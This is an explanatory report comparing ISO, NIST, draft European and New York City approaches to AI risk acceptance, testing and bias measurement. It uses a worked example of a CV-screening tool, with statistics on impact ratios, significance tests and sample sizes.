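ISO's standards do address effects on people, despite the charge that they ignore them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, to document the result, and to take it into account in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to do this impact assessment, including whom to consider and what to write down. ISO/IEC 23894 also advises firms to treat effects on the business separately from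 effects on individuals and society. If the CV firm runs its ISO system properly, it should therefore have a record of how its system could affect the 200 applicants.

This answers the broad version of the complaint, but not a narrower one about what the firm does with the finding. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm looks for risks that help or hinder it in reaching its own AI objectives, and it judges them by its own criteria, using the impact assessment as an input. An auditor can fault the firm for not asking what happens to rejected applicants. If the firm has asked, recorded the 200 and decided to accept them, the auditor has much less to object to. A firm whose objectives include fair treatment of applicants would reach a different decision, but the standard lets firms choose their own objectives.

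The impact assessment is the part of the ISO work that a European assessor is most likely to find useful, because it already describes harm to people. The company's risk register, which lists likelihoods and euro amounts, will probably need more rewriting.

### A risk process under the draft European standard

The steps in prEN 18228 resemble those for medical devices. Senior managers first adopt a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk. The firm then sets the criteria, writes a risk management plan and opens the risk management file.

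The firm then describes what the tool is for and how people might misuse it. CEN-CENELEC's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers both intentional and unintentional misuse. For the CV tool, the intended purpose might be to help a recruiter decide whom to interview. A foreseeable misuse would be an employer rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. The firm must include this misuse in its analysis even if the tool's instructions forbid it.

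The firm then traces how harm could come about. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tendency of the language model to give lower scores to CVs with employment gaps. The risk scenario is roughly the course of events that exposes someone to the hazard. Suppose an employer sets the cut-off at 60, and an applicant who spent three years caring for her father gets 57. She is then in a hazardous situation, because her application depends on the faulty score. The harm occurs when the employer rejects her even though she could do the job.

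The Act defines risk but not harm, so the meaning of "harm" matters more here than the definition of risk, and the drafters had to supply it. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which contains the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, takes its definition from a working version of prEN 18228. Harm includes damage to health and interference with a person's fundamental rights, and it may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. A job applicant who suffers discrimination therefore counts as harmed even if she soon finds a better job.

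In the same draft, the probability of harm depends partly on how far people can avoid or limit it. For example, a job applicant has some chance of limiting the harm if she learns that software scored her CV and can ask a person to look again, but none if she never hears of the tool. The severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can put it right, and whether those affected are under 18 or otherwise at disproportionate risk. The draft doesn't require a number for severity, which is sensible because there is no unit for it. Without a number, two competent analysts could rank the same risks differently, so an assessor would have to read their reasons.

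After estimating each risk, the firm compares it with its criteria, chooses measures, checks that they work and examines the remaining risk. The draft also requires an evaluation of the overall residual risk, which catches combined effects that a list of separate risks can miss. Suppose the firm accepts any single fault that causes the wrongful rejection of at most 1% of applicants. Employment gaps account for 0.5%, unfamiliar foreign degrees for another 0.5% and badly read file formats for 1%. Each fault is within the limit, but if the three groups don't overlap, the total is 2% of applicants, which is again 200 people.

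Finally, the firm keeps collecting information after the sale and uses it to decide whether the analysis still holds. This may be the most demanding part for software built on someone else's language model, because the model's supplier can change the tool's behaviour even if the firm doesn't change its own code.

A firm already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use many of the same meetings, staff and records for risk and quality management. The draft has an annex on ISO 31000. A crosswalk can match the steps of the two processes, but the firm still has to check what was measured at each step.

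### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Although this draft is a product-safety standard, it doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. It requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" and leaves the level to them. NIST's framework likewise prescribes no tolerance for risk, and under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation sets its own criteria. The four approaches therefore hardly differ in how they treat the level of acceptable risk.

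This matters when the firm tries to write a criterion for the CV tool. In this example, half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and the 200 applicants wrongly rejected are 150 women and 50 men. In a trial on similar applications, experienced recruiters wrongly rejected 4%.

| Possible criterion | Result for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects no more than 1% of applicants | Fails, at 2% |
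| It makes no more wrongful rejections than experienced recruiters do | Passes, at 2% against 4% |
| No group's rate of wrongful rejection is more than 1.5 times another's | Fails, at 3% for women against 1% for men |

All three criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data can apply them, but they lead to different conclusions about the same tool. There is a good case for the second, because an employer that drops the tool will go back to recruiters who make twice as many mistakes. But the second criterion would also let the firm sell a product that wrongly rejects women at three times the rate of men. A careful firm would probably require the tool to meet both the second and third criteria, and would then have to fix it.

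The draft does put some limits on this freedom. A firm needs a process for establishing and updating its criteria, with a separate process for the overall residual risk, and one annex deals with the objective evidence behind them. If the firm sets its criteria before it sees the test results, and records the date, an assessor can at least tell that it did not choose them to fit the results. The weak point is updating. Firms need to be able to update criteria when they learn something, but a firm that has just failed its own test could use the same process to loosen them.

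The provider must also consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art". CEN-CENELEC explains this as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. A provider can therefore justify not using an experimental method of reducing bias. This is fair to small firms, but AI changes so fast that accepted practice may well lag behind what a well-informed engineer would do.

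Fundamental rights are harder still. The JRC had warned that drafters could use product-safety standards as a model but would have to add the treatment of rights themselves. The drafters put their advice on how rights protection varies, and on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with rights, in an "informative" annex, meaning one with no binding requirements. It is understandable that they did not try to write fixed rules, because a firm can hardly measure an interference with privacy or equality the way a laboratory measures lead in food. As a result, the binding text gives least help with the kind of risk that most clearly distinguishes the Act from older product law.

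The two approaches still differ in the reasons a firm can give for accepting a risk. Under its ISO system, the CV firm can point to the €40,000. The European draft doesn't count the firm's own loss as part of the risk, so the firm has to explain why 200 wrongful rejections are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the tool with human recruiters or by showing that no feasible change would help. An assessor can then dispute whether the harm to applicants is acceptable.

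### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 compared

The standards for the wider management system differ in the same way. EN 18286, the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires, has many of the same elements as ISO/IEC 42001, including policies, assigned responsibilities, trained staff, controlled documents and reviews. The October 2025 draft even had an annex matching its clauses to those of the ISO standard. However, the two standards have different purposes. The European wording in the table comes from that draft, which was revised before publication.

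| Topic | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation manages its development, supply or use of AI | How a provider keeps its AI systems in line with the AI Act |
| Measure of success | The organisation's own AI policy and objectives | Compliance with the Act's requirements for providers |
| Scope | The firm draws the boundary | The firm draws the boundary, but the Act determines which systems need a quality management system |
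| Controls | A list of 38, from which the firm may exclude some if it gives reasons | Procedures for each duty that applies, with freedom in the technical methods |
| Regulatory duties | Matters the firm has to identify and take into account | Built in, including monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents |
| What a certificate proves | That an auditor found the management system, within its stated scope, to meet the standard | At most the same for EN 18286; it does not prove that a product meets the Act |

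Under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality includes what customers expect, whereas in the draft of EN 18286, according to CEN, quality "pertains to regulatory compliance to the EU AI Act". A CV tool that fills vacancies in a day might please an employer but would still be of poor quality in the draft's sense if it broke the rules on human oversight.

The two standards differ less on scope than people sometimes suggest, because under both the firm documents which systems and parts of the business its management system covers. A firm seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification could include its customer-service chatbot and leave out the CV tool. Its certificate would be valid for the chatbot, so a buyer has to read the scope statement to see what is covered. The draft European standard also tells the provider to determine the scope, but with reference to the legal requirements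 and the intended purpose of its systems. If the firm left the CV tool out, it would be in breach of Article 17, even if its quality management system were otherwise in order.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has an annex of reference controls on subjects such as data, impact assessment and information for users. The firm compares its measures with the list and prepares a "statement of applicability", which names the controls it uses and gives reasons for any it leaves out. This is a reasonable design for a standard that a bank, a hospital and a start-up can all use. A firm can't leave out duties in the AI Act this way. It may choose how to monitor the CV tool after sale, but it can't declare monitoring not applicable.

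The draft of EN 18286 also separates the two kinds of risk. One clause covers risks to how the quality management system works, such as losing the only engineer who understands the test procedure. Another, in the part on making the product, covers risks from the AI system. A firm applying both standards together could do the same, so that it doesn't consider organisational problems in place of possible harm to applicants.

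Article 17 lists thirteen elements for the quality management system. Several have close counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001, including resource management, an accountability framework and data procedures. The firm has to add, or at least rewrite, the strategy for complying with the Act and the procedures for monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. A provider can build the new requirements into an existing quality management system instead of setting up a second one. The draft encourages this and gives the example of a medical-device firm that already follows ISO 13485.

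The two standards also serve different organizations. An employer that only uses the CV tool can obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification for how it manages AI, but EN 18286 doesn't directly help it because Article 17 applies to providers. The tool's provider doesn't need an EN 18286 certificate to sell in the EU because it does its own conformity assessment. A private certificate might reassure the employer's purchasing department, but it is not a decision by a notified body.

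### How Europe came to write its own standards

At first, the European drafters planned to supplement the ISO standards. BSI's *AI Risk Management*, the proposal that led to prEN 18228, dates from before the AI Act was final. It proposed comparing ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and writing a European text to fill the gaps. The standard would have covered effects on "individuals, organisations, market and society" and included checklists of AI risks and countermeasures. Its intended readers included people using AI or affected by it.

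By May 2026 the plan had narrowed to a draft for organisations that provide AI systems. The draft expressly excluded the risks that organisations face, though it kept an annex with examples of hazards. The change came late. In February 2026 the newsletter of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, still described the wide version, while noting that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The narrower text fits the Act better, but one European document can no longer be expected to serve as the firm's general guide to AI risk.

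JTC 21 had already broken with SC 42 in 2024, when it declined to develop two standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one on risk management and the other on trustworthiness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) gave the reason as "the specificities of the European context". At about the same time, JTC 21 took on the quality management standard as a European project.

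The split affected only particular standards. Logging, for instance, stayed a parallel project led by ISO and IEC, and even the quality management project was meant to build on ISO/IEC 42001, among other standards. Europe developed its own standards where the definition of risk shaped the whole document, and kept cooperating where an engineer could do much the same thing under either definition.

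Europe lost time by writing its own standards. They were due in August 2025, but Smith, the project editor of EN 18286, wrote that they would slip into 2026. National standards bodies then rejected the draft of EN 18286 in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. The draft missed both approval thresholds, one for the number of countries in favour and one that weights countries by population. The bodies also submitted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The editor drafted responses, and the working group scheduled five days in London in early March to deal with the disputed ones.

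The failed vote is better evidence of real disagreement than the 1,288 comments, since a comment can be about something as minor as punctuation. It also meant that the draft could not use the shortcut CEN and CENELEC had created for late AI standards, which was open only after a positive enquiry. CEN records that the final, formal vote closed on 11 June, less than five months after the rejection. Either the objections were fairly easy to meet, or some countries accepted a text because of the deadline that they would otherwise have opposed. The drafting discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell which.

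### What the citation of EN 18286 gives a firm

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited EN 18286 in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promises companies a clearer way to show that they comply with the Act, especially Article 17.

The Act's wording makes it less certain than people usually assume that a firm following EN 18286 enjoys a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article for which the standard exists. Under Article 40(1), as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, high-risk AI systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet "the requirements set out in Section 2". Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, while Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. The European Commission's 2025 request for the standards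 also described the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, so, read literally, neither text extends it to Article 17.

There are good arguments for a more generous reading. The Commission asked for a standard on quality management, checked it and cited it, and it would be strange if that citation had no legal effect. In practice, an authority judging a provider's procedures is unlikely to ignore the one standard that the Commission has approved for the purpose. But which reading is right could matter in a dispute, because without the presumption the firm has the burden of proof. The firm can protect itself with little effort by noting, for each of the thirteen elements of Article 17, the procedure that deals with it and the records that show people follow it.

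The presumption is also limited to the requirements that the standard covers, and Article 40(1) allows for standards that the Commission has cited only in part. The firm should therefore read the entry in the implementing decision together with Annex ZA of the standard, which lists the legal requirements the drafters meant to cover. EN 18286 can help to show that the firm has a risk management procedure, but it creates no presumption that the firm's risk analysis is sound or that the firm was right to accept 200 wrongful rejections under Article 9.

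The letters "EN" can mislead here as well. CEN and CENELEC have already published ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, and in early 2026 they were asking the national bodies whether to do the same with ISO/IEC 42001. As ETUC noted, however, ISO/IEC 42001 was not meant to be harmonised under the Act. It continues to gain users in Europe, and Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* reports that a German version is now available. A certificate for "EN ISO/IEC 42001" would not carry the same legal weight as one for EN 18286, because the Commission has cited only EN 18286.

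For the risk analysis itself, the firm has to wait for prEN 18228. The German standards body's entry for the draft, *AI Risk Management* (DIN, 2026), gives the public comment period in Germany as 11 September to 11 November 2026. No result had been published by early December. The draft also depends on prEN 18229-1, another unfinished text, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Parts of that text count as requirements of prEN 18228.

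The delay creates a small problem for EN 18286 too. Its October 2025 draft took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from a working version of prEN 18228 and referred readers to its Annex F on fundamental rights. The May 2026 version of prEN 18228 has no Annex F, and its main advice on rights is in Annex C. That reference is easy to correct, but if comments on prEN 18228 lead to a new definition of harm, it could differ from the one in EN 18286, which is already cited.

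The definition of risk is in the Act itself, so the vote on prEN 18228 can't replace it with the one in ISO 31000. Before the vote, the firm can already record harm to applicants separately from its own losses, fix its criteria before testing and keep the reasons for each decision. It would be unwise to advertise compliance with prEN 18228, because the draft may change without notice, according to its cover page.

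## Deciding how much testing is enough

Once the firm has its criteria for acceptable risk, it has to test whether the CV tool meets them. It must choose what to measure, which result counts as a pass, which CVs to test on, who runs the tests and when to repeat them. The AI Act and the general standards leave most of these choices to the provider. New York City's audit law specifies the measurement and requires an outside tester, but it doesn't set a pass mark either. The most commonly used pass mark is an impact ratio of four-fifths, which comes from American employment guidelines of 1978.

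### Testing under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the Act's rule on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the best measures against their risks, and to make sure that the systems perform consistently and meet the Act's other requirements. Providers can test at any point in development but must do so before the system goes on sale. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, according to *Article 9 risk management system*, another copy of the rule.

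A metric is a measure, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. A threshold is the value that the result must reach or stay below. Defining both before testing is good practice, and the provider is also legally required to do it. "Probabilistic" presumably means that the threshold limits how often the tool may go wrong, since nobody can promise that a language model will never misjudge a CV.

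A provider may also test in real-world conditions. For example, a customer could run the CV tool in the background while its recruiters choose applicants as usual, and the firm could then compare the tool's choices with the recruiters'.

*Article 10*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before sale. "Independent" describes the evaluation, which the provider's own staff can carry out. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, so a firm that sells to hospitals in Portugal can't rely on the CVs of software engineers in Ireland. A provider that doesn't train a model still has to meet these requirements for its test data.

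The European Commission's *Article 15*, the Act's rule on accuracy and robustness, requires an "appropriate level" of both throughout the system's life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. An employer can check this figure, but it can mislead if the metric is poor. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. A tool that rejects everybody is useless, yet it's 95% accurate because it's right about the other 950. The article requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make accuracy claims easier to compare, but it sets no deadline for producing them.

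### The European drafts on testing, bias and data

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has a testing clause with separate parts for the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. CEN-CENELEC places the test plan in the risk management file, so an assessor can compare what the firm intended to test with what it reported. The draft also defines what can be tested broadly enough to include documents such as user guides. The CV firm could therefore test whether recruiters who have read its instructions still treat a score of 60 as an automatic cut-off. That misuse may harm more applicants than a small error in the scores.

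The requirements for accuracy and robustness will come from other drafts, which JTC 21 has renumbered. In February 2026, ETUC listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of prEN 18229. By July, Portail Qualité listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both projects have an official start date of 4 August 2026, but they build on earlier work, since the working group had already dealt with objections to a joint draft in January.

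The change affects anyone who works from older guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to robustness to help firms until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide refers readers to prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to the draft on transparency. The May 2026 version of prEN 18228 also has an outdated reference. It uses the former title of prEN 18229-1, which dates from when that part covered transparency and human oversight as well as logging.

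The new accuracy draft applies to any sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary on the standards website StandICT.eu, so it's unlikely to set a required accuracy for CV tools. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the Act's robustness rules, argues that a good robustness standard would have clear requirements that let providers select the relevant tests, metrics, thresholds and perturbations (deliberate changes to the input). Providers know their products best, but they could also leave out the perturbations that break the tool, so the standard would at least have to make them justify their selection.

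Bias is covered by a separate draft standard, prEN 18283, which the German standards body DIN issued in a November 2026 edition. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (DIN, 2026) addresses bias that is unwanted according to the provider's and deployer's specification of the system. Suppose an employer asks the tool to favour applicants who live within 20 kilometres. The preference is deliberate, but in a segregated city it could exclude most applicants from one ethnic group. The firm should still test the preference, because Article 10 requires it to look for any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

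The companion draft on data sets, prEN 18284, is meant to make words such as "representative" measurable. According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will provide metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and will cover test data. Davenport (2025), the convenor of the group writing both drafts, outlined them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. At that time, the data draft had a passage on the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that the test set shouldn't contain reworded training data, such as a lightly edited copy of a training CV. For the clause on measures of bias, Davenport added "help welcomed".

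Until these drafts are final, firms have to assemble methods from other sources. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods drawn mainly from ISO and IEC standards.

### Tests in the NIST and ISO/IEC documents

NIST's framework covers testing in a function called Measure. An organisation that follows it chooses metrics for its most important risks, records the risks it can't measure, and documents its test sets and tools. It tests the system in conditions similar to those of actual use and examines it for bias, among other things. Colleagues who didn't build the system, or outside assessors, should take part in regular assessments. The framework is voluntary, but this recommendation is stricter than the AI Act, which lets the developers of a hiring tool test it themselves.

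*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI, objects that NIST's functions describe what an organisation does instead of how its model behaves. That description is fair, since a firm could carry out every activity under Measure, find that its tool performs terribly, and still have followed the framework. But the firm would at least have a record of the bad result, and many buyers don't get to see even that much.

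NIST has since published more specific advice. In July 2025 it outlined a possible standard on testing and evaluation, which it hoped to develop and pass to standards bodies. In January 2026 it issued draft practices for running automated benchmarks on language models (AI 800-2). The draft advises evaluators to decide what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark, record the settings they use and report the uncertainty of the result. A February 2026 report (AI 800-3) explains how to calculate that uncertainty. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The CV firm needs the second figure, because its customers will feed the tool new CVs.

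ISO and IEC offer methods for particular kinds of test. *Testing of AI*, part of their 42119 series, applies an established software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Firms following it use a system's risks to decide which tests to run and which to run first. prEN 18228 takes its definitions of a test plan and a test report from the same software series, so the firm can probably write one set of test documents for both prEN 18228 and *Testing of AI*.

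The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when the input changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the European edition of the series' opening overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which a CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, also titled *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes as a way to prove robustness properties. Such a proof holds for every input in a defined range, but it's hard to obtain for a network as large as a language model. Part 3, on statistical methods, was in its final ballot in spring 2026 and suits the CV tool better. The firm could convert 500 CVs from one file format to another and count how many scores move by more than five points. The firm again has to decide how many such changes to tolerate.

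ISO/IEC 4213, which deals with performance, can help the firm avoid the useless 95% accuracy figure above by choosing a metric that counts missed candidates. The existing technical specification covers classification, and the new edition in development adds regression, clustering and recommendation.

### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 takes most of these decisions away from the firm. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the vendor or employer or have a financial interest in either. The firm may commission one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid one.

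The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The data normally come from past use of the tool, and an audit can pool several employers' records. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor can use test data and explain why. The auditor can leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then publishes a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. Researchers who looked for these summaries found few.

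For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, they might be 16 men and 4 women. At that cutoff, the ratio is 4% divided by 16%, or 0.25.

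A yearly audit can also go out of date before the next one is due. If the auditor examines the CV tool in January and the supplier replaces the language model in March, the audit stays valid until the following January, even though applicants now face a tool the auditor hasn't tested. The AI Act sets no fixed interval, but it requires the provider to keep accuracy at an appropriate level and might require a new conformity assessment after a substantial change. A sensible schedule under both sets of rules would be a full test every year and another whenever the model changes.

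### Where each regime leaves the pass mark

| | What to measure | Pass mark | Test data | Who tests a hiring tool | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider chooses, and declares its accuracy metrics | Provider sets it before testing | Relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting | Provider | No fixed interval, but performance must last |
| Draft European standards | Provider chooses, with guidance on bias, data, accuracy and robustness | prEN 18228 leaves acceptable risk to the provider | Metrics for the quality of data sets | Provider, following a test plan | Throughout the life cycle |
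| NIST's framework | Organisation chooses and documents | None | Conditions similar to actual use | Should involve people who did not build the tool | Regularly |
| ISO/IEC testing documents | A choice of methods and metrics | None | Depends on the test | Organisation decides | Depends on the risks and changes |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | None | Past use, or test data if there is too little | Independent auditor | Every year |

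The regimes agree most in the pass-mark column. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical approach to certification, finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system stays within it. New York City doesn't even require the employer to set a limit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law, though anyone suing it for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence.

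Bisconti and Galisai pointed out that a general standard can hardly set one error limit for every use of AI. Sector regulators may also add their own demands, such as clinical validation for medical devices. But without a common limit, two firms can both claim to have passed their tests when one accepted five times as many errors as the other. An assessor therefore has to ask for the test result, the limit used, and the reasons for choosing that limit.

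A threshold also determines how many tests the firm needs. Suppose it decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of applicants, and it wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit. It tests the tool on 1,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged, and the tool wrongly rejects 15 of them. The observed rate of 1.5% is under the limit, but the true rate could be higher because the sample depends partly on chance. A standard calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, so the firm can't be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. If the tool makes 60 errors in 4,000 CVs, the observed rate is still 1.5%, but the upper bound falls to about 1.9% and the tool passes.

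The firm needs at least 149 tests, all without errors, to claim with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below 2%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests would be 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 149. To make the same claim separately for ten groups of applicants, the firm needs at least 149 CVs from each group, or 1,490 in all. It often has the fewest CVs from small groups, so an overall pass may be very weak evidence of how the tool performs for them.

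None of this works if the firm uses the wrong CVs. A sample of 4,000 CVs from one bank gives a precise answer about that bank's applicants, but the calculation can't correct for applicants missing from the sample.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

Unlike Local Law 144, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a numerical threshold. If a group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intends it. The agencies could also count a smaller gap if it was statistically and practically significant, and might not count a larger one if it was based on small numbers.

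Federal agencies now make little use of the rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to deprioritise enforcement based on disparate impact, the legal theory behind the rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles federal complaints about job discrimination, then told its staff to close complaints that rested on that theory alone. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, in 1991, and the order could not repeal that law. Many states also have similar laws. For the CV firm, the risk now comes mainly from private claims and state authorities.

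Two invented employers that use the CV tool show how the four-fifths rule can disagree with a test of statistical significance.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Women selected | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| z | About 2.5 | About 1.3 |
| Statistically significant at the usual 5% level | Yes | No |

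The value z compares the gap between the two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women who applied, and p is the overall selection rate. For the large employer, p is 550/2,000, or 0.275. The denominator is about 0.020, so z is 0.05 divided by 0.020, or 2.5. If the tool favoured neither sex, a gap at least this big would turn up in only about 1% of such samples. For the small employer, p is 0.34 and the denominator is about 0.095, so z is 0.12 divided by 0.095, or about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 20% of the time. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is above 1.96, and American courts have often applied much the same test by looking for a gap of two or three standard deviations.

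The impact ratio measures how large the difference is, and z measures how hard it is to explain the difference by chance. The small employer's ratio is alarming, but selecting two more women would have raised it to exactly 0.80, which passes. The employer's data are compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. "Not significant" therefore doesn't mean that the tool is fair, and the employer should collect more data before it draws a conclusion. With the same selection rates and 1,000 applicants of each sex, z would be about 5.7.

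Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even small differences can be statistically significant. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply, and the tool selects 30% of the men and 29.5% of the women, the difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.4), but the impact ratio is 0.98 and many people would consider the gap trivial. A vendor with millions of records will find a significant difference in almost every comparison, while an employer with 60 applicants will rarely find one.

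When an employer selects most applicants, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule despite a large disparity in rejection rates. If a tool selects 95% of men and 80% of women, the impact ratio is 0.84, which passes. But the tool rejects 5% of the men and 20% of the women, so a woman is four times as likely to be rejected. In a first screening that removes a minority of applicants, the rejection rates may be more informative than the impact ratio that New York City requires.

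Even when the two tests agree, they don't show whether the tool chooses people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random, without regard to their ability, would do well on both. A gap may also have a cause that the employer can defend, such as a legally required licence that fewer women hold. To judge this, an assessor needs evidence about the job and about whether another method would select equally good people with a smaller gap.

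### Choosing a measure of bias

Knowing which applicants can do the job also lets a tester compare selection rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose that 400 of the large employer's 1,000 male applicants and 320 of its 1,000 female applicants are qualified. The tool selects 280 of the qualified men and 240 of the qualified women, along with 20 unqualified men and 10 unqualified women. The totals are still 300 and 250, so the impact ratio is still 0.83. But a qualified man has a 70% chance of selection and a qualified woman 75%, so by this measure the tool slightly favours women.

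ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers several such measures. Demographic parity compares selection rates, as the impact ratio does. Predictive equality compares how often the tool wrongly selects unqualified people from each group. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a useful tool generally can't equalise all of these measures at once, so someone has to decide which matters most. The document places acceptance criteria in the first stage of a system's life, which is the right time to make that decision.

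But the 400 and 320 figures depend on somebody's judgement of who was qualified. If that judgement came from recruiters who undervalued women's experience, the true number of qualified women is higher and the 75% is wrong. Selection rates don't depend on that judgement, which is a good reason to publish them even if the firm prefers another measure.

European law has no numerical threshold like four-fifths to settle the choice. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, treats the fit between fairness measures and the law as a problem in its own right, along with the use of statistics in court. *Standardised bias?* questions how far standards bodies can feasibly and legitimately resolve such matters. When it appeared, the only published European documents on the subject were technical reports and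 specifications. For now, the sensible course is to report selection rates and error rates together and explain any conflict between them.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

The firm can't do any of these calculations without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. EU privacy law makes this fairly simple for sex, which is ordinary personal data. Ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are special categories, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids firms to process unless an exception applies. The AI Act requires the CV firm to look for discrimination against these groups, so the firm could be required to run a test using data that the GDPR forbids it to process.

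The original Act dealt with this in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data for bias testing under strict conditions. The European Union deleted that paragraph in the July 2026 amendments and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The firm may use such data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

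- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits on reuse and up-to-date security measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the firm documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
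- The firm's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The amendments also extend the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. An employer can therefore check whether its own use of the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic group. This matters because the employer may have chosen a cut-off that the provider never tested. The extension doesn't oblige the employer to check. The permission is also available before the requirements for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, so that providers can prepare.

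The hardest words to apply are "strictly necessary". Davenport explained in 2025 that the drafters were not standardising the old Article 10(5), partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and partly because nobody on the committee knew how to standardise that phrase or "cannot be effectively fulfilled". The new article keeps both phrases, so a firm has to make its own case that it meets them, and a privacy authority could later disagree.

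The first condition suggests starting with 1,000 invented CVs, submitting each one twice with a different name, and comparing the scores. If the same CV scores lower with a typically Turkish name than with a typically German one, the firm has found a bias without using data on anyone's ethnic origin. But the test only detects a reaction to the name. It would miss a tool that marks down foreign degrees or career gaps, because both versions of the CV contain them. A firm that has run the paired test and can explain what the test misses has a much stronger case for needing real data.

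The ban on access by other parties makes independent audits harder, because an auditor who calculates impact ratios by ethnicity normally wants to see the records. The auditor could instead write the test, watch it run on the firm's own computers and take away only the counts for each group. It is unclear whether an auditor working under the firm's instructions counts as an "other party", so a cautious firm would use this arrangement.

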